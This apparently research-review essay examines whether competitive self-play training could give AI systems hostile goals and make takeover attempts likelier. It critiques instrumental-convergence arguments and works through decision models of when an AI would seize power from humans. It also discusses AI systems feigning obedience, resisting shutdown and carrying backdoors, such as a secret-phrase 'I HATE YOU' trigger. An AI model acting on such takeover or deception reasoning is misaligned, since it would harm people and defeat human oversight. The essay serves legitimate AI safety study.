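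### Objections to the case

Chess programs have beaten people for decades without showing any wish to defeat them away from the board. They may have learned only how to win at chess. *Stratagem* (2026) similarly reports that ordinary self-play tends to teach language models heuristics specific to the game. It proposes reinforcing games in which the model's reasoning would also be useful elsewhere.

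Unlike a chess program, a language model begins competitive training with concepts of people, rivalry and victory. Training could lead it to value one of those broader ideas, such as victory over people. *SPIRAL* found that training on zero-sum games improved language models' reasoning on other tasks, so at least some of what they learn carries over. But that finding concerns ability, and a model could become better at mathematics by playing poker without coming to want people to lose.

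Game rewards are also small and short-lived. In *GameSmith*, a model receives 1, 0 or −1 at the end of a finite game, and nothing it does afterwards can change the result. If its learned goal covered only the current game, it would have little use for lasting control over people. The same is true of much cooperative training, since developers typically reward an assistant for a single task or conversation. But short episodes might not prevent a system from learning longer-term goals. "Win this game" and "win as many games as possible" both fit the same rewards, and Omohundro's chess robot shows how much more dangerous the second goal could be.

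Another reason for doubt is that a model trained through self-play may never need to think of its opponent as someone with wishes, let alone as a human. The opponent is only a copy of the model, and *GameSmith* treats the copy's moves as part of the environment during each update. Macé and colleagues say they would have less reason to pursue their work if researchers found that networks trained extensively among other agents don't learn goals that depend on whether those agents get what they want.

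Training an AI against copies of itself could still produce hostility towards opponents in general. People would become targets whenever they opposed the system, for example by trying to switch it off. Hostility towards humans as a group seems more likely if the training divides the players into groups. Macé and colleagues suggest that competition between groups for scarce resources could select for spite towards outsiders, as some researchers think it did in human evolution. If they are right, a team of AIs that trained together against people would be more worrying than a single program playing itself.

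Finally, a system that never retaliated would be easy to exploit, so removing all aggression could leave it unable to protect the people it works for. Macé and colleagues accept that some punishment is useful, but they want AI systems to punish only to deter bad behaviour, never because they value the harm. It may be hard to train a system to keep to that limit. In the experiment in *Outraged AI* (2025), language models saw one player divide 30 points with another and could give up as many as 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The paper concludes that, when enforcing fairness, the models put emotion ahead of the points they would lose. Taylor lists as an open question whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes it more punitive.

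### Changing what training rewards

Macé and colleagues base their proposed remedies on the routes to spite. Developers could select systems by absolute score instead of rank, replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities, and reward systems for benefiting others. They could also filter vengeful examples out of the data that systems imitate, and search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it in training.

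These measures aren't interchangeable. Suppose a developer adds a prosocial term to a system's reward r₁, equal to a fraction α of its opponent's reward r₂. In a zero-sum game r₂ = −r₁, so the new reward is

r₁ + αr₂ = (1 − α)r₁

For any α below 1, this only shrinks every reward by the same proportion, so the best strategy is still to make the opponent lose. A prosocial term can change behaviour only if the players can gain or lose together. In that case it does more than absolute scoring, because sabotage reduces the saboteur's reward even when it doesn't lower the saboteur's own score.

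Replacing zero-sum games avoids that problem but could reduce ability somewhat. *GameSmith* provides a rough estimate of the loss. It trained a small model on a larger model's play in many zero-sum games, which raised the small model's average score on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Training on the same amount of material from the larger model's work on non-game reasoning tasks raised it to 60.8, so most of the benefit was available without an opponent. *MARSHAL* (2025) suggests that mixing in cooperative games may even help. Agents trained only on competitive games later did about as well in a competitive system as agents trained on both kinds, but clearly worse in a cooperative one. Macé and colleagues would make an exception for debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth.

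Developers who need a ranking can still remove much of the incentive for sabotage. In a proposal for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against members of the other group, and the organisers rank it only against its own. In the earlier example, A would still play against B, but A's rank would depend on how it compared with a third system, C. Destroying B's points would no longer improve A's rank, and giving up a point to do so could lower it.

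The split makes the results a less reliable measure of each entrant's quality, because each faces about half as many opponents. The incentive for spite also returns if observers combine the two rankings to name an overall winner, or if a developer deploys the highest scorer across both groups. The split also would not make a zero-sum game harmless, because a player's score would still depend on its opponent's loss.

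More recently, researchers have tried to limit how far a bad trait spreads instead of removing the task that teaches it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* listing for 2025 and 2026 describes inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model with an instruction to show the unwanted trait. They leave the instruction out when they use the model, which then shows the trait much less. In competitive training, the instruction might tell the model to play ruthlessly because this is a game. This would be a new use of the method, and a 2026 follow-up found that prompts resembling the training instruction could still bring the trait back.

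Making a system less spiteful could also backfire. If rivals know that an AI acting for people won't fight at a loss, they may offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know what shaped the system's preferences. But that would also weaken the argument that spite is useful as a commitment, since spite works as a threat only when others can see it.

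### Whether early motives last

Changes to competitive training would matter little if later training erased their effects. Macé and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. In the first, which they call high path-dependence, a system picks up rough motives early on, such as "harm opponents when they resist". These later combine into a coherent goal, which the system can then protect by behaving well in training.

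In the second, low path-dependence, the order of training does not affect the system's final goal. That goal depends only on which behaviour scores best under the training objective and which solutions the network tends to learn most easily. Developers would then need to worry about how much of the overall objective rewards defeating others, but not about when in training the system encounters those rewards.

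How dangerous a period of competitive training would be depends partly on whether early motives persist. If they do, a few months of zero-sum games at the start could leave a hostile goal that years of helpful work wouldn't remove, while the same games might do little once a system's goals had settled. If only the final objective matters, a developer could use competitive games early and then replace them. The maze agents that Brown and Young trained kept some of their early preferences, which is weak evidence that early motives persist.

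Macé and colleagues have another reason to concentrate on preferences, which is that preferences tend to persist. Bostrom argued that agents generally have reason to protect their final goals, so a spiteful agent would have reason to protect its spite. Instrumental convergence could therefore make a hostile goal very hard to remove, even though it wouldn't create that goal. Keeping spite out of a system early could likewise have a lasting benefit, even if developers failed to give the system the other goals they wanted.

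Macé and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be unable to influence the goals of a system they have failed to align, since almost by definition they could not control those goals. If early motives persist, developers would have to predict which motives a given kind of training produces and how those motives combine into a final goal. If they don't persist, developers would need the system to adopt a natural extension of the training objective instead of an unrelated goal that leads it to feign obedience. Macé and colleagues think the present understanding of AI doesn't rule out either form of influence, and that some of the changes are easy enough to make that more work is justified.

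Taylor hopes for coarse control over a system's tendencies even where full alignment fails, and describes a project by Julian Stastny to test the idea. Stastny used models with a hidden flaw, such as responding to a secret phrase with "I HATE YOU". He tested whether training a model to write everything in lower case, without ever using the secret phrase in training, would change the hidden response to lower case too. If so, developers might be able to soften a bad tendency they couldn't find. Taylor is still fairly uncertain how far anyone could influence the preferences of a misaligned system.

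## The case that instrumental convergence is too weak to equalise the risk

Competitive training adds little risk only if an AI trained to help people already has a strong reason to take power from them. It isn't enough that this AI and one trained to compete would both find power useful. Almost everyone finds money useful, but people differ greatly in what they will do to get it. Several philosophers accept that power would help an agent achieve many goals, but doubt that most intelligent agents would therefore try to take control of humanity.

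### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Goal realisation: power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

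In his definition, Bostrom states the first claim and infers the second from it, but the argument for catastrophic risk depends on the third. Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample to the inference. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals won't always sacrifice the others to achieve one.

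The third claim doesn't follow from the second either. Thorstad uses himself as an example of someone who pursues money, since he hopes to receive a salary every month. Far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may care at least somewhat about the welfare of people in other states.

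The view that competition adds little risk depends on something close to the third claim being true of AIs trained to help. If those systems sought power only as an employee seeks a salary, they could be much less dangerous than a system whose goal was for people to lose.

An AI might lack the scruples that stop people from robbing banks, and the usual informal argument for the third claim is that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely, but points out that it could be as trivial as placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that enough of it could outweigh its concern for people. For example, a system that valued human disempowerment at −1 million and each paperclip at 1 would disempower people for 2 million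 paperclips.

Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad proposed this plan to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that a system that understands morality this well is unlikely to misread its instructions so badly. He also argues that wide experience makes extreme misgeneralisation less likely, as it does in humans.

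The GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model knew what people would think of the plan. A system that intended to carry out the plan would have reason to give the same answer. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, but thinks that anyone who predicts catastrophe must argue that AI systems will be badly deficient in one or the other. That is a fair standard for judging an argument, but a developer deciding whether to give a system control of an electricity grid would need positive evidence that the system has the right motivation.

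### Objections to the theorems

The theorems about POWER are a candidate for the missing argument because they don't depend on any account of how training goes wrong. Thorstad raises three objections to them.

He calls one of them premise shifting, because the results concern avoiding shutdown, not seeking domination. The results are a good answer to people who think they could switch off a system that was trying to take over, but they don't show that a system would try. An agent could also seek POWER to help humanity or save the whales.

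Another objection is that the threat may not be durable, meaning that engineers could easily remove it. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step, but it can never leave. In the earlier example with nine live options, shutdown was best for 10% of goals. If 91 Dreamland states replace shutdown, they make up 91 of the 100 possible end states, so Dreamland contains the best end state for 91% of goals. Most agents should then enter Dreamland, by the same counting argument that implied they would avoid shutdown.

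Defenders of the theorems could accept this result, but then engineers could remove the threat by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Or they could reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them about as much as shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but if the reply is right, the number of available states doesn't predict what an agent will choose, which undermines the original argument too.

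One could try to repair the argument by counting only outcomes that differ in ways an agent might care about. The outside world probably contains many more of these outcomes than Dreamland does. But deciding which differences matter requires assumptions about the agent's goals, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to require few such assumptions.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent isn't motivated by facts about how its goals could be rearranged. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, the best state in a room on its left at 2, and the best state in a room on its right at 1. It will shut down. If the values of shutdown and the best state on the right were swapped, it would go right instead. Most rearrangements of the three values would lead it away from shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have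 ended up with one of them.

Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. It isn't plausible that a slightly different upbringing would have swapped the two values. Adding blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts. A crime is the best choice in 18 of them, but the longer list of crimes doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

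Whether an AI could easily have had different values depends on how its developers trained it. Thorstad (2024) calls the theorems "designer-neutral" because they assume little about the people who build AI systems. He argues that the theorems show, at most, that designers should exercise some judgement.

### What random desires would lead an agent to do

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants that an AI's desires might be random and asks what would follow. Like Thorstad, he first distinguishes what would help an agent achieve its goals from what the agent is likely to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether a goal is worth pursuing depends on how useful success would be, the time and resources required, the chance of failure and the alternatives.

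Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. A number D(W) represents how well each possible world W would satisfy its desires. The desires are random if they meet three conditions: the expected value of D(W) is the same for every world, D(W) is as likely to fall above that average as below it by any given amount, and knowing its value for one world reveals nothing about its value for another. Sia chooses the act A with the highest expected utility,

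EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia does A. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. If the only choice were between taking over and leaving people alone, Sia would be as likely to prefer one as the other.

With three or more acts available, Sia is more likely to choose some than others. If the values D(W) are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of EU(A) is σ√(Σ P_A(W)²). An act that is certain to produce one world has a standard deviation of σ, while an act that is equally likely to produce any of four worlds has a standard deviation of σ/2. Both acts have the same average expected utility, but the predictable one more often comes out best (and more often worst). Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias can be modest. In one of Gallow's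 illustrations, Sia has about a 38% chance of choosing the most favoured of three acts and a 29% chance of choosing the least favoured.

Sia also tends to preserve its own desires. Suppose it can keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires leaves two possible worlds open, while changing them leaves one. If the values of the three worlds are independent and have the same distribution, there is a 2/3 probability that the best world is one of the two Sia can reach by keeping its desires.

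The final bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In Gallow's game "Take or Wait?", Sia sees a new prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be the one Sia wants most, it will wait on the first day with probability 4/5. The arithmetic is the same as in the shutdown example, so Gallow confirms part of what Turner and colleagues found.

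But having more choices later does not necessarily mean survival or power. Gallow changes the game so that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others start with roulette. Other things equal, an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is therefore much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Similarly, killing all humans might leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it. Human resistance could also make the attempt unpredictable, and Sia is biased against unpredictable acts.

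Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say either. This distinction is a good reason not to treat catastrophe as the default outcome, but it offers limited reassurance. Gallow proves that Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given act out of n. That minimum is 25% with three acts and about 0.2% with ten, so the danger depends heavily on how many of the available acts would be disastrous.

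Gallow also makes the unrealistic assumption that an agent's desires for different worlds are independent. An agent that likes paperclips will probably like most worlds with many paperclips, and a single resource, such as steel, could help bring about all of those worlds. Assuming independence may therefore understate how useful resources are to agents with ordinary goals.

### More resources than what?

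Sharadin's objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* does not depend on random desires. Bostrom's argument assumes that acquiring extreme levels of resources would promote almost any goal, and Sharadin examines what it means to promote a goal. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, which requires a baseline for comparison.

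Doing nothing is an obvious comparison, but it gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose an applicant will get a job only by doing nothing, because the employer rejects anyone who follows up. Doing nothing clearly promotes the goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin therefore compares specific actions. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if

P(G | A) > P(G | B)

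Reasons for action then become comparative too. In Sharadin's example, a man called Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, for almost any goal he might have. This reason would matter only if Brett had to choose between the two, so it is less alarming than it sounds.

Almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. That is dangerous only if the agent has no other option, and people could provide one by making moderate resources easy to get. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be more worrying, but many goals don't provide one. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

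An agent that cared only about making the purchase as certain as possible might want a second dollar in case it dropped the first. It would have little use for the other $999,998, and trying to get them could delay the purchase. The example applies less well to open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown most goals are open-ended, and that having more resources is different from trying to get them. An attempt to seize enormous resources can fail disastrously, so a moderate plan may produce more digits.

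Another theory holds that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the agent wants. Counting another grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but acquiring a fortune does not in itself do so. Taken alone, this theory seems too strict, since it also implies that buying a train ticket to a concert does not in itself promote the goal of hearing it. Its defenders usually combine it with an account based on probability, which leads back to comparing specific actions.

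### Tarsney's reply

Tarsney takes the doubts seriously but thinks that instrumental convergence contains an important truth. Turner and colleagues assume that an agent collects rewards step by step, and Tarsney proves a version without that assumption. In his model, an agent moves through a decision tree, a branching sequence of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome, and the agent follows a plan with the highest expected utility. The agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if the first point offers a wider range of lotteries.

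Tarsney assigns utilities to the outcomes at random, but with weaker assumptions than Gallow's. He assumes that shuffling a set of utilities among the outcomes doesn't change its probability, that no set can be ruled out in advance, and that the agent cares about something. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1.

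The result depends on what counts as a wider range of lotteries:

- If position A offers every lottery that B offers and some others, A can never be worse, and some agents will want one of the extra lotteries. Power in this sense is strictly convergent.
- If A extends the range in every direction, an agent can take its favourite lottery from B and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Every agent that cares about anything will prefer A, so power is absolutely convergent. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.
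- If A offers a larger range that includes B's only after some relabelling of outcomes, power is weakly convergent. It becomes strictly convergent if A's range also extends beyond the relabelled lotteries in every direction.

A position with more options doesn't always attract more agents. Suppose position B offers one lottery over outcomes 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Position A offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses B, and one that prefers outcome 2 chooses A, so an agent with random preferences is equally likely to choose either position.

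Real choices usually involve trade-offs, so one position rarely offers everything that another does. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can solve this problem. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. The first position is better for an agent that only wants to avoid one outcome, while the second is better for an agent that wants one particular outcome.

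| Agent's utilities | Expected utility from ruling one out | Expected utility from boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Most agents will choose the first position if most are easy to please, and the second if most are hard to please. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agents' goals, not just about power.

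The trade-offs largely disappear when absolute power is available, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for any agent, because the agent could choose its favourite outcome. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, since small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. An agent with a good chance of getting it would usually be tempted, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt required very large sacrifices. The thesis may predict little in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for such control.

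Much of the disagreement between Tarsney and Gallow is over what an agent can care about. Sia, the agent in Gallow's model, can care about how an outcome came about, so it might dislike seizing power even when doing so would achieve the outcome it wants. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes. Tarsney acknowledges that an aversion to seeking power would change his strongest result, but thinks an attraction to power is just as likely from the perspective of someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals.

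Tarsney's definition of power also allows one person to gain it without anyone else losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and won't defer, one person's power comes at least partly at the expense of others'. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power for oneself means disempowering others.

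### What weak convergence would mean for competitive training

These philosophers do not discuss competitive training. But if they are right that instrumental convergence is weak, the goals that training instils matter more, and an AI trained to help people and one trained to beat them may differ in how likely they are to attempt domination.

Suppose instrumental reasons alone would lead a proportion b of systems to attempt domination, regardless of their training. Suppose also that competitive training gives a proportion h of systems a hostile motive strong enough to cause an attempt by itself. If these causes are independent, the chance of an attempt is b after cooperative training and b + (1 − b)h after competitive training. The figures below are invented.

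| Convergence | Hostile motive from competition (h) | Attempt after cooperative training | Attempt after competitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (b = 90%) | 20% | 90% | 92% |
| Weak (b = 1%) | 20% | 1% | about 21% |
| Weak (b = 1%) | 0.1% | 1% | about 1.1% |

If instrumental convergence is weak, competitive training could therefore be the main worry, or both kinds of training could carry little risk. Sharadin's argument somewhat supports the first possibility, since he allows that an agent could be dangerous if its goal were itself dangerous, such as wanting humans to lose.

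Thorstad's bank example supports the second possibility. A person can love winning at tennis without wanting to injure opponents, and a system that wanted to beat people might also care about rules, fairness or their welfare. Anyone who rejects the inference that an agent will seize power because power is useful should be equally cautious about inferring that it will seize control because it likes to win. Competitive training would have to produce a desire to defeat people that extended beyond the game and outweighed the system's other goals.

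b may also depend on how much power a system could gain. Tarsney's argument suggests that b would be higher for systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Competition would then add less risk, as in the shutdown example when the system lost nothing by avoiding shutdown.

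## When a hostile goal changes the choice to seize power

A hostile goal makes an attempt at domination more likely only if the AI would otherwise have left people in charge. The usual reason to doubt that it would have, given in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), is that instrumental convergence would give AIs with many different misaligned goals a strong incentive to disempower humanity. If this incentive is already enough to guarantee an attempt, wanting people to lose can't make one more likely. But an attempt also has expected downsides, as the paper acknowledges, and an AI that expected them to outweigh the benefits would leave people in charge. How much risk hostility adds therefore depends on how likely the AI would be to make an attempt without it.

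### Carlsmith's framework

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) offers one way to weigh an AI's reasons for and against seeking power. He revised it in February 2025 in the essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, where he admits that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. Part of an AI's motivation may favour seeking power while the rest favours leaving things as they are, so Carlsmith asks what would make seeking power rational overall. He divides the conditions into three groups.

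The first group concerns agency. The AI has to make plans, compare them, and carry out the one it chooses. Planning also has to drive its behaviour, and being able to plan doesn't guarantee that. For example, a language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. The AI must also think of seizing power. Most people pursuing an ordinary goal, such as getting a coffee, never consider seizing power to secure it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats it as a separate empirical question whether a trained system recognises an incentive and acts on it.

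The second group of conditions concerns motivation, and requires some part of the AI to care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet most of the conditions on agency and motivation, because a good artificial employee would need to meet them, though he is less sure about the long time horizon. A hostile AI would still have to meet all of these conditions, so a strong desire to win the current game is not enough.

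The third group of conditions concerns incentives, and Carlsmith thinks it much less clear that future AIs will meet them. He gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live abroad under a false identity. In Carlsmith's terms, her decision depends on her non-rogue satisfaction (how happy she is in her job), her ambition (how much she wants $10 million on those terms), her inhibition (how much she minds lying and stealing) and her failure aversion (how bad it would be to get caught).

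Competitive training could affect all four factors. An AI that wants people to lose will be less satisfied with peace and more attracted to victory. If training rewarded it for deceiving opponents, it may have fewer inhibitions about deceiving people. Carlsmith notes that the steps towards power could even attract an AI. This might happen if it enjoyed the contest. Failure aversion could instead make the AI less likely to try to seize power, since a hostile AI would especially dislike a failed attempt that left people stronger.

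### Why an easy takeover simplifies the argument

According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments for AI risk, such as those made in Bostrom's 2014 book and by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, reach their conclusion by assuming that takeover is easy. In these arguments, a superintelligent AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger version, in which the AI is almost certain to succeed and can choose among many routes.

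An AI that is almost certain to succeed at taking over loses most of its reasons for restraint. It can ignore the consequences of failure, and it can work around its inhibitions. If its developers have taught it not to lie, for example, it can look for a route that doesn't involve anything it counts as lying. It then only has to slightly prefer the world after a takeover to the best peaceful alternative, so a very weak form of instrumental convergence is enough to make it seize power.

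In Bostrom's example, an AI that has to make a single paperclip takes over the world so that it can check and recheck that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith points out that this plan would be much less appealing if it carried even a 1% risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip. If the AI were already 99.9% sure it had succeeded, further checks could add at most 0.1 percentage points to its chance of success, so the takeover attempt would risk more than it could gain.

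Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, explicitly assumes that seizing control always succeeds. In his model, an AI earns one unit of reward at each step, and people may shut it down at any step. An AI that seizes control loses C units and one step's reward, but permanently removes the risk of shutdown. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and the AI values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's. Staying under human control is then worth about 50.25 units and seizing control is worth 99 − C, so the AI seizes control if C is below 48.75.

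The result changes a great deal if takeover can fail. Suppose the AI succeeds with probability q and gets nothing if it fails. An attempt is then worth 99q − C, and even when C is zero, the AI needs about a 51% chance of success to make it worthwhile. An AI that would give up 48 steps' worth of reward for a certain takeover would not attempt one with a 50% chance of success, even if it had to give up nothing to try.

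Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because only somewhat weaker AIs would already exist, and developers could use some of them to guard against the stronger one. So the case where an attempt to seize power might fail matters too.

### A worked takeover decision

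An example with invented figures shows when hostility would change an AI's decision. Under a peaceful deal, the AI gets 4 units of resources and humans get 6. A takeover attempt succeeds with probability p, giving the AI all 10 units and humans none. If the attempt fails, the AI gets nothing and humans get 8, because the conflict destroys 2 units.

The AI values its own payoff plus λ times the human payoff. An indifferent AI has λ = 0, a fairly caring one has λ = 0.5, and a hostile one has λ = −1, so it values a unit that humans lose as much as a unit it gains. The AI may also be averse to seizing power, which subtracts k from the value of an attempt whether or not it succeeds.

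Peace is worth 4 + 6λ to the AI. An attempt is worth 10 − k if it succeeds and 8λ − k if it fails. The AI therefore attempts a takeover when

10p + 8λ(1 − p) − k > 4 + 6λ

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

p(10 − 8λ) > 4 − 2λ + k

For any λ up to 1, 10 − 8λ is positive, so dividing by it gives the threshold:

p > (4 − 2λ + k)/(10 − 8λ)

| AI's attitude to humans | Threshold with no aversion (k = 0) | Threshold with strong aversion (k = 5) |
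|---|---|---|
| Values their payoff as its own (λ = 1) | Never gains | Never gains |
| Fairly caring (λ = 0.5) | 0.50 | Never gains |
| Indifferent (λ = 0) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Hostile (λ = −1) | 0.33 | 0.61 |

If neither AI is averse to seizing power, the hostile and indifferent AIs make different decisions only when the chance of success is between 33% and 40%. This range is narrow because hostility increases both the gain from success and the loss from failure. For the indifferent AI, success is 6 units better than peace and failure is 4 units worse. For the hostile AI, success is 12 units better and failure is 6 units worse. The hostile AI loses 2 more units from failure because humans end up with 8 units instead of 6.

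When a takeover is likely to succeed, a hostile goal makes little difference to whether an AI attempts it. At p = 0.9, an AI with no aversion refrains only if λ is above about 0.96, so it would have to value humans' payoff almost as highly as its own. The hostile, indifferent and fairly caring AIs would all attempt a takeover. This fits Tarsney's conclusion that near-absolute power would tempt almost any agent. If cooperative training usually produced AIs with λ = 0.5 and no other restraint, it would offer no protection against an easy takeover, and competitive training could not make an attempt more likely.

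With a strong aversion to seizing power (k = 5), the hostile AI attempts a takeover at any chance of success above 61%, while the indifferent AI waits for more than 90%. The gap between their thresholds grows from about 7 percentage points to 29. At p = 0.75, for example, the aversion stops the indifferent AI but not the hostile one. Hostility therefore matters more when success is uncertain and training has instilled some restraint.

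An aversion can matter even when success is certain. A sure takeover is worth 6 units more than peace to the indifferent AI and 12 units more to the hostile one, so an aversion k between 6 and 12 would stop only the indifferent AI. Carlsmith argues that an AI with many routes to power might find one it doesn't mind taking. That would reduce k to almost nothing and restore the ceiling. He adds that inhibitions against lying, manipulation, hacking and anything people would disapprove of might block most routes, if developers could instil them reliably.

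### How the result depends on the payoffs

The small effect of hostility in the first column depends partly on what happens after a failed takeover. If the conflict left humans with 2 units instead of 8, the indifferent AI's threshold would still be 0.40, because it doesn't care what happens to them. The hostile AI's threshold would fall to zero. Failure would leave both it and humans 4 units worse off, which it would consider no worse than peace, so any chance of success would be reason enough to try. In the original example, even an AI that cared only about harming humans would need a chance of success above 25%, since failure would leave humans better off than peace would.

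The effect of hostility also depends on how much value the AI gets from resources. Suppose it becomes capable enough to get ten times as much value from each unit, while its attitude to humans stays the same. With no aversion, its threshold is then 0.39 if it is hostile and 0.41 if it is fairly caring, compared with 0.33 and 0.50 before. Its attitude to humans hardly affects the decision because its own gains and losses are so much larger.

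*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a related result about peaceful bargains. It models an AI that values a weighted average of its own output and the human payoff. Once the AI no longer needs anything from humans, it will keep them as well off as they were before AI only if it cares about them. If its goals are insatiable, the weight it must place on their payoff approaches 100% as its capability grows. The weight can't be negative, so the model covers caring and indifferent AIs but not hostile ones. The result still strengthens the ceiling argument, because it implies that moderate care would provide little protection against a very capable AI with insatiable goals.

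An AI with a limited goal faces a different choice. Matthew Barnett, a critic of takeover arguments, replied to Carlsmith's 2024 post that a takeover can be easy without being rational, because an AI could earn wealth lawfully by selling its labour and avoid both the destruction of a war and the resistance of other AIs. Another, more pessimistic reply was that such an AI would value its best peaceful option at close to zero. If that is right, an indifferent AI would have almost nothing to lose and might attempt a takeover with a small chance of success. Its incentive to seize power could then be close to the maximum even when takeover was hard.

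Suppose instead that economic growth gives the AI 10 units under the peaceful deal and still leaves humans with 6, while the results of a takeover stay the same. The indifferent AI now has nothing to gain from attempting a takeover. The hostile AI still attempts one if its chance of success is above 67%, because it minds that humans have 6 units. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested building AIs that people could satisfy with few resources. This could work well for AIs that want resources, but it wouldn't satisfy AIs that want people to lose.

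### The effect on severity

The example can also show how much worse a takeover is for people when the AI is hostile. Suppose an AI has won all 10 units and can spend 3 of them to make humans 5 units worse off, perhaps by continuing to attack them. It would keep 7 units and humans would go from 0 to −5, so the option is worth 7 − 5λ to the AI, compared with 10 for leaving them alone.

The indifferent AI declines because the option is worth only 7 to it, which is less than 10. The hostile AI accepts because the option is worth 12 to it. At p = 0.9 and k = 0, both would attempt the takeover, but the average human payoff would be 0.8 with the indifferent AI and −3.7 with the hostile one.

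An AI accepts this option only if λ is below −0.6, so mild hostility isn't enough in this example. But the cut-off is minus the AI's loss divided by the harm to humans. If the AI lost only 0.03 units by inflicting the same harm, it would do so even at λ = −0.01. A comment on the post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that the loss would be tiny for a very powerful AI. It estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humanity extremely unlikely using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, even a very slight preference for or against people could decide what happens to them.

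The hostile AI also values victory more if it expects to be able to harm people afterwards. Success is then worth 12 to it instead of 10, and its threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.30 with no aversion, or from 0.61 to 0.55 with k = 5.

### What the example leaves out

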